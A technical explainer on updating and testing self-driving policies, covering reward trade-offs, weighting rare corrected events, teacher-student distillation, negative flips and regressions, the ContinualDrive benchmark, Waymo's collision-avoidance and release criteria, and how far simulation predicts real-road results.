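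The loss of progress suggests that the rewards conflict. Suppose the same kind of penalty applies to the cyclist, with 0.4 points deducted for each step at 60 centimetres, so that a ten-step pass loses 4 points. Suppose also that waiting loses 20 metres of progress. If the reward for progress is 0.1 points per metre, waiting gives up 2 points and is the better choice. At 0.3 points per metre, it gives up 6, and the policy learns to squeeze past. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress got the car moving again with no major loss of safety, while a large one made the policy worse. According to Yang and colleagues, developers usually tune such weights by hand, and an improved combined score can hide a trade-off between safety and progress.

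Gao and colleagues, for example, used a reward that penalised collisions and distance from the expert's path. When they removed the collision penalty, the policy still completed 68.8% of routes without a violation, but its average time to collision with road users ahead fell from 8.2 to 7.5 seconds. A developer who checked only that percentage would have missed the smaller safety margin.

A policy may also ignore whatever the developer leaves out of its training labels. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on a policy built for a simulated driving contest, warns that the planner can run a red light because its training labels did not include the state of traffic lights. A learned reward carries a related risk. When Ren and colleagues trained their policy directly to get high scores from the model that scored paths, it passed 77.3% of the test scenes, compared with 81.6% when it copied the paths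 that model had selected. On scenes with an obstacle and oncoming traffic, the directly trained policy's pass rate fell to 36.7%, below that of the deployed model. The researchers suggest that the policy drifted towards paths that the scoring model had never learned to score.

To limit such drift, developers can keep the new policy close to the old one. The *AXE* policy pays a penalty for departing from its imitation-trained version, and training adjusts only about half a million added parameters while the 48 million original ones stay fixed. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a policy that learns only a correction to the path and speed that the original model plans. In general, the developer minimises a sum such as

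w₁L(ordinary driving) + w₂L(corrected events) − w₃J + w₄D,

where L is the imitation loss, D measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and the developer chooses the four weights. A large w₄ protects the old behaviour but may also preserve the habit of squeezing past cyclists.

Most of this evidence comes from simulation. *X-World 1.6* reports that road testers noticed qualitative improvements after training of this kind, but gives no measurements. Yang and colleagues find that tests on real vehicles are scarce and differences in cars, sensors and scenarios make the results hard to compare.

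### Variations on the event

The developer can vary the scene so that the policy learns more than how to wait for one particular cyclist beside one particular van. Waymo's simulator can change the weather and time of day of a real scene in response to a text prompt, and engineers can specify what the other road users and traffic lights do. Combining five cyclist speeds, five starting positions and four road widths, each with and without an oncoming car, would produce 200 versions of the van scene.

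The right action varies across the 200 versions. If the other lane is clear, the robotaxi can often swing wide and pass safely, and if the cyclist has already pulled well ahead, it need not wait behind the van. A developer who copied the target "wait" into every version would teach the car to stop behind vans. The planner or the reward has to evaluate each version separately, and the set should include scenes in which driving on is correct, so that the policy learns when to wait and when to proceed.

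The variations also reflect what the engineers thought was important. If they never replace the van with a skip or a taxi with its door open, the policy may not learn to be as cautious around these. The developer can test the correction more fairly on real events of the same kind that it has kept out of training. Without such a test, a high pass rate on the 200 versions may only show that the policy has learned those versions.

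### How much the event should count

Suppose the developer now has 2,000 corrected examples of the event and 10 million examples of ordinary driving. If training samples every example equally often, the corrected examples make up 0.02% of the training data and may change the policy very little. If the developer raises their share to 20%, training samples each corrected example 1,250 times as often as an ordinary one.

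That much weight can distort the policy. Suppose the policy's input from 50 metres back doesn't show whether a cyclist is about to come round a van. The right speed is 25 mph in 999 approaches out of 1,000 and 10 mph in the other one. A policy that minimises the squared error outputs the average, just under 25 mph. If the rare approach counts 1,250 times as much, the average drops to about 17 mph, and the car slows beside every van. Heavy weighting can also make the policy lose other skills.

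Gao and colleagues varied the share of takeover samples in training from 10% to 100%. These samples made up less than 2% of the data available in the first round of their experiment. The policy drove best at 20%, got gradually worse above that, and was at its worst when it trained on takeovers alone. The best share will differ between fleets, but the result supports weighting takeover samples well above their natural frequency while still training mostly on other driving.

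The 2022 Waymo experiment also supports this. The policy that imitated recorded actions failed in 5.8% of the hardest scenes after training on the hardest 10% of segments, but in 7.7% after training on the hardest 1%, even though the smaller set matched the test more closely. The smaller set had a tenth as many segments, which may explain part of the difference.

### From the large model to the car

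Waymo still has to distil the corrected behaviour from the large teacher model into the smaller student that drives the car. If the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to waiting and 0.1 to passing, the student is trained to match both probabilities, usually by minimising the divergence Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for an action and q is the student's. Waymo designs its onboard model to mirror the structure of the foundation model so that more of what the teacher has learned carries over.

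Da Col and colleagues measured how much performance can be lost between teacher and student. In their reconstructed scenes, the teacher scored 64.8% and its two students 41.8% and 37.1%, partly because the teacher received the exact position of every road user while the students received only camera images. In a separate experiment, teacher and students received the same information, and the teacher scored 93.3%. A student that produced steering and acceleration commands, as the teacher did, scored 93.0%, while one that produced a planned path scored 87.8%. Differences in what the two models receive and produce can therefore account for much of the loss.

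The teacher that drove best in that experiment did not produce the best student either. It drove 3.7 kilometres per infraction and its student drove 2.1, while a teacher that drove 3.2 produced a student that drove 2.9. The first teacher relied on a memory of earlier moments, which its student did not have. Similarly, a teacher might wait beside the delivery van because it detected a cyclist disappearing behind it two seconds earlier. A student given only the current image, which shows a van and an empty lane, could not learn from that example when to wait.

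## What an update can break

Suppose the retrained policy now waits behind the cyclist and passes every test of that situation. The same training may have changed how it drives elsewhere, so the developer also has to look for situations that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not.

### Regression, negative flips and forgetting

A regression is a drop in performance after an update. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) took the term from the software industry and defined a way to measure regression in image classifiers. A negative flip is a test case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The paper's negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a study of language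 models, divides instead by the number of cases the old model got right, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.

A policy can regress without any test flipping from pass to fail. If the car used to leave pedestrians 1.5 metres of clearance and now leaves 0.9, it still passes a test that requires 0.8. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a related loss, in which an update makes a model less robust as well as less accurate on particular cases.

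Catastrophic forgetting is one cause of regression. A network loses an ability it learned earlier because training on new material changes the parameters that ability depended on. Retraining from scratch can avoid forgetting but still cause regressions. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier trained on the same data from different random starting values. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would produce negative flips (new errors on images the old copy classified correctly) on 5.2% of the images and leave the accuracy unchanged.

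### Why engineers can't trace the change

For ordinary code, engineers limit retesting through change-impact analysis. They trace which functions call the changed one and which data those functions share, then rerun the tests that cover them. If only the door-locking and pickup routines call a changed function, they might rerun 300 tests out of 20,000. The method can miss indirect effects, such as a changed function that runs more slowly and delays another, but it usually narrows down what needs retesting.

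In a retrained network, different situations share parameters, so tracing the effects of an update can't rule out a change in the car's behavior in any of them. An engineer can list the parameters that moved most, but she can't tell from the list whether the car still yields at roundabouts. The analysis is still useful for the code around the network. If the update doesn't change the brake controller, she can show that its code is identical, although the new policy may send it commands it has never received before.

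Ordinary training doesn't confine the change either, because it reduces the average error without constraining particular cases. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) links flips to small margins, where a slight shift in the model can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A developer might therefore start by retesting the scenarios in which the car only just stopped in time under the old software. But cases that the old model handled confidently can flip too. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* looked for signals, available when a language model answers, that could predict which correct answers an update would break, and found none that worked universally. If the same holds for driving, the developer has little choice but to rerun every scenario.

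### Forty new failures behind a better score

Suppose the developer runs both versions on the same 10,000 scenarios. The old version passes 9,700. The update fixes 100 of the 300 failures but fails 40 scenarios that the old version passed.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 9,660 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 100 | 200 |

Suppose an update fixes 100 failures in a test of 10,000 scenarios but introduces 40 new ones, raising the pass rate from 97.0% to 97.6%. Someone who sees only the two scores can work out that there are 60 fewer failures, but not that the new version fails 40 scenarios the old one passed. Those 40 may also have something in common. If 30 of them are among 200 scenarios with cyclists at night, and no failures in that group were fixed, the group's pass rate has fallen by 15 percentage points while the overall rate has risen. *Towards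 Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that aggregate measures can obscure rare failures of this kind.

Counting flips is still not enough, because failures differ in how much harm they do and how often the situation arises. The change in expected harm per mile is

ΔH = Σ eᵢhᵢ(nᵢ − oᵢ),

where eᵢ is how often situation i occurs per mile, hᵢ is the harm if the car fails in it, and nᵢ and oᵢ are 1 if the new or old version fails and 0 if it passes. Suppose all 100 fixes concern uncomfortable stops, with a harm of 1 each. Of the 40 new failures, 38 are also uncomfortable stops and two are collisions with pedestrians, with a harm of 100 each. If all the situations are equally common, the update removes 100 units of harm and adds 238. If the two pedestrian situations are ten times rarer than the rest, it adds only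 58, and the update comes out ahead. The developer has to estimate the frequencies and choose the weights, and the verdict depends on both.

The table also gives a better statistical test than the two scores do. McNemar's test ignores the 9,860 scenarios in which the versions agree. If neither version were better, a scenario on which they disagree would be equally likely to go either way. With b passes broken and c failures fixed, the test statistic is

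z = (c − b)/√(b + c),

which is 60/√140, or about 5.1. An imbalance that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Treating the scores as if they came from two separate sets of scenarios gives a z of only 2.6, because that calculation includes the luck of which scenarios happened to be hard. Both versions faced the same ones, so that luck cancels out.

The choice of statistical method matters more in a smaller test. With 2,000 scenarios and the same proportions, the update would fix 20 failures and introduce 8 new ones, raising the score from 1,940 to 1,952. Treating the two scores as independent gives about a 24% probability of a difference at least this large by chance. The exact form of McNemar's test, which pairs the results by scenario, gives 3.6%.

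McNemar's test assumes that scenarios are independent, but 200 variations of one recorded scene are not. It also detects only an imbalance between fixes and breaks. An update that fixed 70 scenarios and broke 70 others would show no difference, though someone would still need to look at the 70 that broke. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns regression tests for learned simulators, treats a newly failing test as a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault, since the test itself may be wrong.

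### Seven updates to a planner in service

In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) counted flips in planners trained on recorded human driving from nuPlan, a public dataset with its own simulator. Their benchmark, ContinualDrive, starts with a planner that represents the version in service, updates it seven times and compares the results with the original. They divided 413,939 training samples from 2,142 logs into seven groups by scenario type, such as following a lane or waiting for a pedestrian, and used one group for each update. They kept an eighth group, high-speed driving, for testing only.

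The researchers used two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which take in a map and the positions of road users rather than camera images. PlanTF has about 2 million parameters, and they trained its starting version themselves. Diffusion Planner has about 6 million, and they started from its published weights.

Each planner was updated using four methods. Full retraining could change every parameter. Adapter training froze the original network and trained only small layers inserted into it, equal to 1.6% of PlanTF's parameters and 0.6% of Diffusion Planner's. The third method added replay to adapter training, mixing in examples from earlier groups from a store of 512 per group. The fourth instead added gradient projection, which removed from each training step the part that would most affect how the adapters respond to earlier groups.

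After the seventh update, each planner drove 56 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds. It passed a scenario if it caused no collision, stayed within the drivable area, drove in the right direction, and made at least a fifth of the expected progress. The table shows the main run, in which other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Update method | PlanTF: passes lost / gained | PlanTF: passes | Diffusion Planner: passes lost / gained | Diffusion Planner: passes |
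|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | 32 | – | 48 |
| Full retraining | 19 / 4 | 17 | 14 / 3 | 37 |
| Adapters | 12 / 4 | 24 | 28 / 2 | 22 |
| Adapters with replay | 9 / 5 | 28 | 1 / 2 | 49 |
| Adapters with projection | 9 / 3 | 26 | 1 / 3 | 50 |

PlanTF's loss of 19 passes against 4 gained is very unlikely to be chance (McNemar's exact test, p = 0.003), while a loss of 9 against 5 gained could easily be (p = 0.42). The researchers repeated every method with a second random seed and with the groups in reverse order. Over 12 runs each, PlanTF lost 146 passes and gained 56, and Diffusion Planner lost 107 and gained 23. None of the 24 runs measurably improved on the original in simulated driving. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, even Diffusion Planner with replay fell slightly, from 558 passes to 547.

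Most of the decline in Diffusion Planner's performance came from one update, on a group labelled "stationary in traffic". With adapters alone, this update increased the average distance between the planned and the recorded path by 8.2 metres in the other six groups. The damage was 1.75 to 2 times as large as under full retraining. Replay and projection prevented more than 97% of it when the group came last. When the group came first, they had nothing stored from earlier groups, and the damage was as bad as with adapters alone, although the next update undid most of it.

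Many of PlanTF's individual results changed with little effect on its average. In the main run, a typical update changed the result in 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it trained on, while the overall pass rate there fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Some of these changes come from the randomness of training. Two runs of the same method with different seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios, so a developer needs to know how many results change with the seed alone before attributing changes to the new data.

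The study also shows why forgetting and regression need separate measures. The usual measure of forgetting compares the final planner's score on a group with its score just after it learned that group. For PlanTF, that difference was 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to distinguish from zero. But the final planner scored 0.135 lower than the original version. Most of that loss was already present when the planner finished training on each group, so the forgetting measure did not include it.

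All 12 updated versions of PlanTF drove worse than the original in simulation, but a developer who checked only how closely the planned paths matched human ones would have approved six of them.

These results don't give a flip rate for a commercial fleet. Li and colleagues divided up an existing dataset instead of using fleet data collected over time, and they had no flagged failures to correct. The group labels are loose, and only 4% of the training samples in the "stationary" group are actually of that type. With 56 scenarios, the tests couldn't reliably detect score changes smaller than about 0.14 to 0.17. The researchers also left out a form of weight averaging used in the published version of Diffusion Planner, and this omission may have contributed to the planner's collapse. They kept none of the data used to train the original versions, though a company could keep and replay such data.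 When they trained on all seven groups at once, much of the loss disappeared, but neither planner beat its original driving score. The study does show that standard ways of updating a planner can break a large share of what it did before, even when the new data consist of competent driving.

### How Waymo compares releases

One of Waymo's twelve acceptance criteria deals directly with regression. According to Favarò and colleagues, the company predicts a release candidate's collision rate per million miles at each level of severity. It bases the prediction on collisions and near collisions from testing and past operations, combined with simulated ones. Waymo compares the predicted rates with a human benchmark and with the rates of earlier releases, and it links the changes to particular pieces of engineering work. For example, if the predicted rate of minor collisions rises after an update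 to merging, engineers can look at merging first.

Separating the rates by severity prevents a large drop in scrapes from cancelling out a rise in serious crashes. But if an update prevents two serious collisions with cars and causes two with cyclists, the rate of serious crashes stays the same. The process might catch this, because the same criterion includes a check on specific types of interaction and another criterion covers pedestrians and cyclists. Favarò and colleagues don't mention counting the scenarios that passed before the update and fail after it.

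Reviewers at Waymo also receive a "hillclimbing report" of measures that engineers can take often and compare between releases, to confirm that a change improved performance and behaves as expected. For the cyclist beside the van, such a measure might be the average gap when overtaking cyclists. The report informs reviewers but isn't one of the formal criteria. It's well suited to showing that a fix worked, but a measure chosen because engineers expect it to improve is unlikely to reveal damage where they didn't expect it.

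No criterion has a formal veto. Favarò and colleagues say that a single event can nevertheless block a deployment, and that this has happened.

### Defences and what they cost

Replay has the best support in ContinualDrive. It increased the number of samples the planner had to process by 19–24%, and it requires the developer to store old data and choose which to keep. A small random store will probably miss rare situations. If one sample in 10,000 shows a horse on the road, a store of 512 has about a 5% chance of containing one. A developer can deliberately keep rare cases, but only those it knows about.

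Adapters take little compute to train, and the developer can remove them to restore the old network exactly. They limit how many parameters change, but every input still passes through them, so the car's behavior can change in any number of situations. They also leave less capacity for learning the correction.

The developer can also distil the old policy into the new one, ideally only where the old one was right. Yan and colleagues tested this by retraining an image classifier of the same design. Distillation cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, and the new model's error rate was 30.5% instead of 30.3%. Giving more weight to images the old model had classified correctly barely helped on one dataset and made flips more common on another. Averaging the outputs of many networks lowered the flip rate to 1.7%, but took about 16 times as many parameters, which is hard to fit in a car's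 computer. For driving, the developer must also decide where the old policy was right, or distillation will preserve faults such as passing too close to cyclists.

A frozen regression suite, a fixed set of scenarios that every candidate must drive, detects damage but doesn't prevent it. Its main drawbacks are the computing time it takes and the upkeep it needs as roads and traffic rules change. It also becomes less informative with use, because engineers fix whatever fails in it. After several releases, they have fixed the in-service version's faults on the suite, so an equally good policy trained from scratch would do worse on it. Hiding some scenarios from the engineers reduces this bias.

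### Would a ban on negative flips make improvement impossible?

A safety board could require that an update fail no scenario the old version passed. An update could meet this requirement and still be an improvement, for example by passing the same 9,700 scenarios as the old version and 100 more. But such an update is hard to produce. Yan and colleagues note that copying the old model gives zero flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) but no improvement, and none of their methods reached zero. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) recounts how other researchers wrote the requirement as a strict constraint, with flips at zero or below a cap, and then relaxed it into an ordinary part of the training objective.

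A developer could limit what an update breaks by keeping the old policy and using the new one only where the old one is known to fail, such as behind cyclists near parked vans. But the software that recognises those situations can make mistakes. The car may also have to run both policies, and after ten such updates it could have eleven to choose from.

It is also difficult to confirm that an update causes no flips from pass to fail. Suppose the simulator varies other road users' behaviour at random, and 0.1% of passes turn into failures when the same software runs again. If the old version passed 9,700 scenarios, it would fail about ten of them on a second run, and so would not meet a zero-flip requirement itself. Running each scenario many times and comparing pass rates solves this, but takes many times as much computing. Zero flips among 9,700 independent passes would show, with 95% confidence,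 only that the flip rate in similar scenarios is below about one in 3,200.

Some flips are also desirable. If a test requires the car to clear the street within 20 seconds, the old version may pass by squeezing past the cyclist, and the corrected version may fail because it waits. A blanket ban on flips would block the correction because of that one failure.

A more workable rule would allow no new failures in scenarios where someone could be badly hurt. It would cap the number of new failures in other scenarios and require a person to examine each one before release. The developer would have to finalize the list of severe scenarios before seeing the results. The rule would also need to set a minimum number of test scenarios, because any limit on new failures is easier to meet with 100 scenarios than with 10,000.

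## What simulation can show about an updated policy

Developers mostly use simulation to look for failures that an update has introduced. Simulators differ in what they copy from a recording and what they allow to change. Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 65 mph in the right-hand lane of a freeway. A driver in the left lane, about to miss his exit, cuts across into the robotaxi's lane 15 metres ahead of it, at 50 mph. The old software brakes after 0.8 seconds at 4 m/s², and the gap shrinks to 4 metres. An update that braked equally hard but half a second later would leave about 70 centimetres.

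### Four ways to simulate a cut-in

In the simplest form of log replay, the new software receives the recorded sensor data and plans a path, but the car's recorded motion doesn't change. This open-loop test would show that the new version plans to brake later, but not the 70-centimetre gap, because the next images come from a car that the old software had already slowed. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared three driving policies whose predictions were about equally accurate in open loop. When one of them had to drive on its own output, its error grew much larger the further ahead it planned.

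In another form of replay, the new policy controls the simulated robotaxi while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This would expose the 70-centimetre gap. But if the robotaxi brakes harder than it did under the old version, a lorry behind it will continue at its recorded speed and may hit it. Lu and colleagues found false collisions of this kind in their tests.

In closed-loop simulation, the lorry driver reacts to the robotaxi. The driver who cuts in may also give up and swerve back if the robotaxi doesn't slow. Testers can therefore find knock-on effects, such as the updated robotaxi swerving into the middle lane and forcing a third car to brake. The results depend on how well the simulated drivers imitate real ones. Some researchers use "closed loop" more loosely, for any simulation in which the tested car's actions change what it senses next, even if the other road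 users only follow recorded movements.

Counterfactual simulation estimates what would have happened if someone had not intervened. Suppose a test driver grabbed the wheel when another car cut in, and the recording shows a near miss. To estimate whether the software would have crashed without her, the developer simulates it driving on from the moment she took over. The simulation can estimate what she prevented, but the recording doesn't show what the other driver would have done if she hadn't taken over.

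These simulations can all run on a map with moving boxes, which doesn't test whether the car would have detected the other vehicle in time. Testing that requires sensor data. Waymo (2026) introduced a World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and lidar images. In one demonstration, the simulation follows a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and then switches to generated images. A developer could use such a model to repeat the cut-in with a boat in tow. A Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews that the model lets the company explore situations its fleet never observed. There is therefore no recording of such a situation to compare the simulation with.

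### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes the company's most fully documented simulation test. The test covers conflicts that other people start, such as when a driver cuts in front of the Waymo car. It excludes failures of the car's own equipment, which Waymo tests separately.

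Engineers first list the conflicts that could arise in the ODD by combining types of road user, manoeuvres and road features. They then check the list against crash databases, videos of human near-crashes and Waymo's own driving. When Waymo prepared to launch in San Francisco, it started from the scenarios it had used in suburban Chandler, Arizona. In its data, groups of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so it added scenes in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the car's path. It also added a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck.

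Most scenarios come from sensor recordings made on a closed track. Drivers act out a conflict with a safe margin, and engineers then change the positions or speeds in simulation until a collision becomes likely. Mannequins replace people when the manoeuvre is too dangerous. Engineers build entirely synthetic scenes for conflicts that a track can't reproduce, such as those at high speed or with a tram.

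The candidate software then drives every scenario. A data centre may run the software faster than the car's computer does, so the simulator adds the delays that occur in each part of the software when that part runs slowly on the road.

The benchmark is a simulated human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". Waymo describes it as an always-attentive driver that does not exist in the human population. Its response time comes from data on sober drivers who were watching the road. It rises in a straight line with the time the surprising event takes to unfold:

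response time = a + b × (duration of the surprise).

A smaller value of *a* makes the modeled driver respond faster. Waymo uses a smaller value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so the software has to match a faster human in those conflicts. Victor writes in *Carefully managing risk as we scale* that the model also gets three attempts at each conflict: braking only, braking and steering left, and braking and steering right. Waymo keeps the best outcome, whereas a real driver has to choose one. In Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it drove the car that had to respond. Waymo (2022) reported that its software avoided more crashes than NIEON in simulations of fatal crashes from the Chandler area.

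A conflict that NIEON always avoids, or can never avoid, would not help distinguish good software from bad. Engineers therefore slow NIEON down in steps and check that its failure rate changes. If the rate doesn't change measurably within a group of scenarios, they add more scenarios to that group.

Waymo counts two outcomes, collisions and serious injury events. A serious injury event is a collision whose estimated probability of serious injury exceeds 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. For both outcomes, the software has to do at least as well as the NIEON benchmark in each group of similar conflicts, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. In the version that Favarò and colleagues described in 2025, each scenario raises its group's score if the software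 does better than NIEON and lowers it if the software does worse, and the minimum passing score varies by group.

Suppose the software crashes in 20 of a group's 300 cut-ins and NIEON crashes in 26. The software passes, even if NIEON avoided a crash in 10 of those 20. Grouping prevents good results with cars from offsetting bad ones with cyclists, but good results can still offset new failures within the same group.

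The evaluation for San Francisco and central Phoenix used more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of the scenarios involved pedestrians or cyclists. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries, but they do not give the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed easily or narrowly.

Waymo describes one regression. In a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing in front of the car, the candidate had more simulated collisions than the previous release. The old version braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Compared with the NIEON benchmark, the difference was a single collision, because the new version's earlier braking also changed when NIEON began to react. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no changes. That may well have been right, but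 the case also shows that the benchmark's result partly depends on how the tested software drives, so an update can change both scores at once. Comparing the new release directly with the old one, as Waymo also did, avoids this problem.

Two limits of the test matter for the freeway cut-in. First, it does not estimate the risk that someone outside the original conflict, such as the lorry driver, runs into the robotaxi after it brakes, so an update that always brakes as hard as possible could score well and still cause rear-end crashes. Second, the scenario set can miss some kinds of conflict. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by test drivers, all in conflicts that others had started, and found that the set did not cover 106 of them. One in four is a large share for a set that engineers had assembled specifically for those streets. Almost half of the 106 involved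 vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways, and Waymo added scenarios for them.

### From near misses to a collision rate

Waymo does not weight the collision avoidance scenarios by how often they occur, so they can't produce a crash rate. Its readiness review uses a separate prediction of collisions per million miles. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, published an early version of the method. They counted every actual contact on the road, however minor, and added those that counterfactual simulation predicted if the test driver had not taken over. In a simplified form, the rate is

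R = (C + Σ pᵢ)/M,

where C is the number of actual collisions, pᵢ is the simulated probability that interrupted event i would have ended in one, and M is the distance in millions of miles.

Suppose a candidate drives 2 million miles with test drivers, has one collision and produces 40 near misses. If the simulator gives each near miss a 10% chance of becoming a collision, the predicted rate is (1 + 4)/2, or 2.5 collisions per million miles. But suppose simulated drivers give way more readily than real ones, and the true chance is 20%. The rate is then 4.5. If the human benchmark is 4, the simulator's error makes the candidate look better than human drivers when it is worse.

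The prediction for serious crashes relies even more on models, because a further calculation estimates the chance of injury from the speed and angle of each simulated impact. If 2% of the five expected collisions would be serious, the prediction is 0.05 serious crashes per million miles, even though the test may have included none.

Waymo can add miles by running new software in simulation on driving it recorded earlier, which it calls a simulated deployment. This covers far more miles than test drivers could before each release, and Kusano and colleagues say it also finds situations that the previous release handled and the new one doesn't. But once the new version departs from the recorded path, the simulator has to generate what happens next. Comparisons with human drivers also need care, because crash databases leave out many minor collisions of the kind a robotaxi's sensors record.

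### Does a simulated pass predict a pass on the road?

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in reality. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes it from flakiness, which is when repeated runs of the same test give different results. A simulator can have a reality gap without being flaky if it produces the same wrong result every time.

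Waymo has published results from running its collision avoidance evaluation about ten times with identical software. In 95% of cases, the collision score for a group of scenarios changed by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenarios in the group. The groups average about 370 scenarios, so a typical group's score could move by five or six collisions with no change in the software. An update that adds three collisions to a group would be hard to distinguish from this noise without repeated runs.

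To check the simulator against reality, Waymo recreates about 70 scenarios on a test track before each launch of a driverless service, using the same candidate software as in simulation and soft mannequins that the car may hit. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track does, and if the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Kusano and colleagues say the simulator gives a conservative estimate of collisions. This is the best public evidence that Waymo's simulated passes are informative, because it compares the same software in the same situations.

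This check is still small and selective. The totals would match even if the simulator and the track disagreed about which five scenarios ended in a collision. Even perfect agreement in 70 randomly chosen scenarios would only show, with 95% confidence, that the two disagree in fewer than about 4% of similar scenarios. The scenarios also aren't random. They include only targets that a car can safely hit, so track tests can't confirm the simulator's result for a cut-in by another car at freeway speed.

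*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a paper on testing in simulated rain, distinguishes whether engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality from whether that gap changes the conclusion of the test. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, give an example where the two questions have different answers. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. One driving system was a neural network that steered from camera images. The other was modular, with separate software for planning, control and detecting obstacles with a depth sensor. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while a computer inserts virtual objects into its real sensor data. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a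 collision or a departure from the lane.

| Test | Real track | Full simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Full simulation wrongly failed software that worked on the hard course, and wrongly passed software that crashed there or left its lane in the unfamiliar room. Both systems passed every run in every setting on an easier course, and the modular system also did so in the unfamiliar room. A developer who had checked the simulator only on easy cases would therefore have found no disagreement between settings.

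The simulator also overestimated how far the car travelled by 30% for the same throttle commands. Yet when the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs both on the real track and in simulation. The movement error was easy to measure but did not affect the result. The false passes came from sensor data that was too clean.

These results come from very few runs with a toy-sized car and a simulator based on a game engine, so they don't provide an error rate for a commercial simulator. Individually, only the result in the first row is clearly more than chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.008, against 0.08 and 0.10 for the others). The results do support Waymo's choice to build most of its scenarios from real sensor recordings, which resemble the mixed-reality runs more than the fully simulated ones. That advantage shrinks as Waymo moves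 to synthetic sensor data, and Kusano and colleagues say that heavy use of synthetic scenarios requires validated sensor simulation. They also reran the whole scenario set in simulated light fog, but the result depends on whether the artificial fog affects the sensors as real fog does.

### Simulated drivers and rare events

A simulator needs realistic driver behavior as well as realistic images. Engineers often check the behavior by starting the simulator from a recorded moment, running it many times and counting how often the simulated drivers act much as the real driver did. If the simulated driver abandons a cut-in in 30 of 100 runs, and about 30% of real drivers in similar recordings do too, the model is well calibrated on that point. Engineers can make the same comparison for speeds, gaps and reaction times.

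A realism score averaged over ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how well a simulator models rare conflicts. Suppose 80% of simulated drivers abandon a cut-in when the robotaxi fails to slow, compared with 30% of real drivers, and a crash follows whenever the driver persists. The simulator then predicts 20 crashes per 100 such events instead of 70. If such cut-ins make up one scene in 10,000, the error will hardly affect the average realism score, but it will make an update that brakes too late look much safer than it is.

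*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), another survey, warns that simulated traffic only partly reflects rare events and that small differences in local driving culture can significantly change how people interact with automated cars. A driver model trained in Phoenix might therefore yield too often in a city where people drive more aggressively.

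### Testing in generated worlds

World models that generate sensor data could reduce the cost of testing rare scenes, but they need the same kind of validation. One measure of their realism, FID, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), a paper from the Chinese carmaker, reports that generated video for six cameras scored 19.6 for 21-frame clips and 58.9 for 211-frame clips. Generated images may therefore become less realistic as a simulated drive gets longer.

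Generated images can score well and still mislead a driving policy, for example by omitting a distant brake light. *WorldLens* (2025) therefore gives the same planner real and generated video and measures how far apart its planned paths are. It also lets planners drive in the generated world and scores how well they complete their routes. The path comparison is more relevant to release, because a generated world could be easy to drive in without being realistic.

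Xiaomi compared its simulator with tests on real vehicles by running six versions of its driving policy in both. It reported correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are negative presumably because a high score in one test corresponds to few failures in the other. According to the company, both tests also ranked the six versions in the same order. The chance of six ranks matching exactly at random is 1 in 720, so the simulator seems to reflect real differences between the versions in these two faults.

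With only six versions, however, a correlation of 0.88 is consistent with a true value from about 0.24 to 0.99. Xiaomi gives these two faults as examples, without reporting the number of test drives or how much the versions differed. It's easier to rank a crude early version below a polished one than to rank two consecutive releases. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the best version is safe, because a simulator that halved every crash rate would produce the same ranking.

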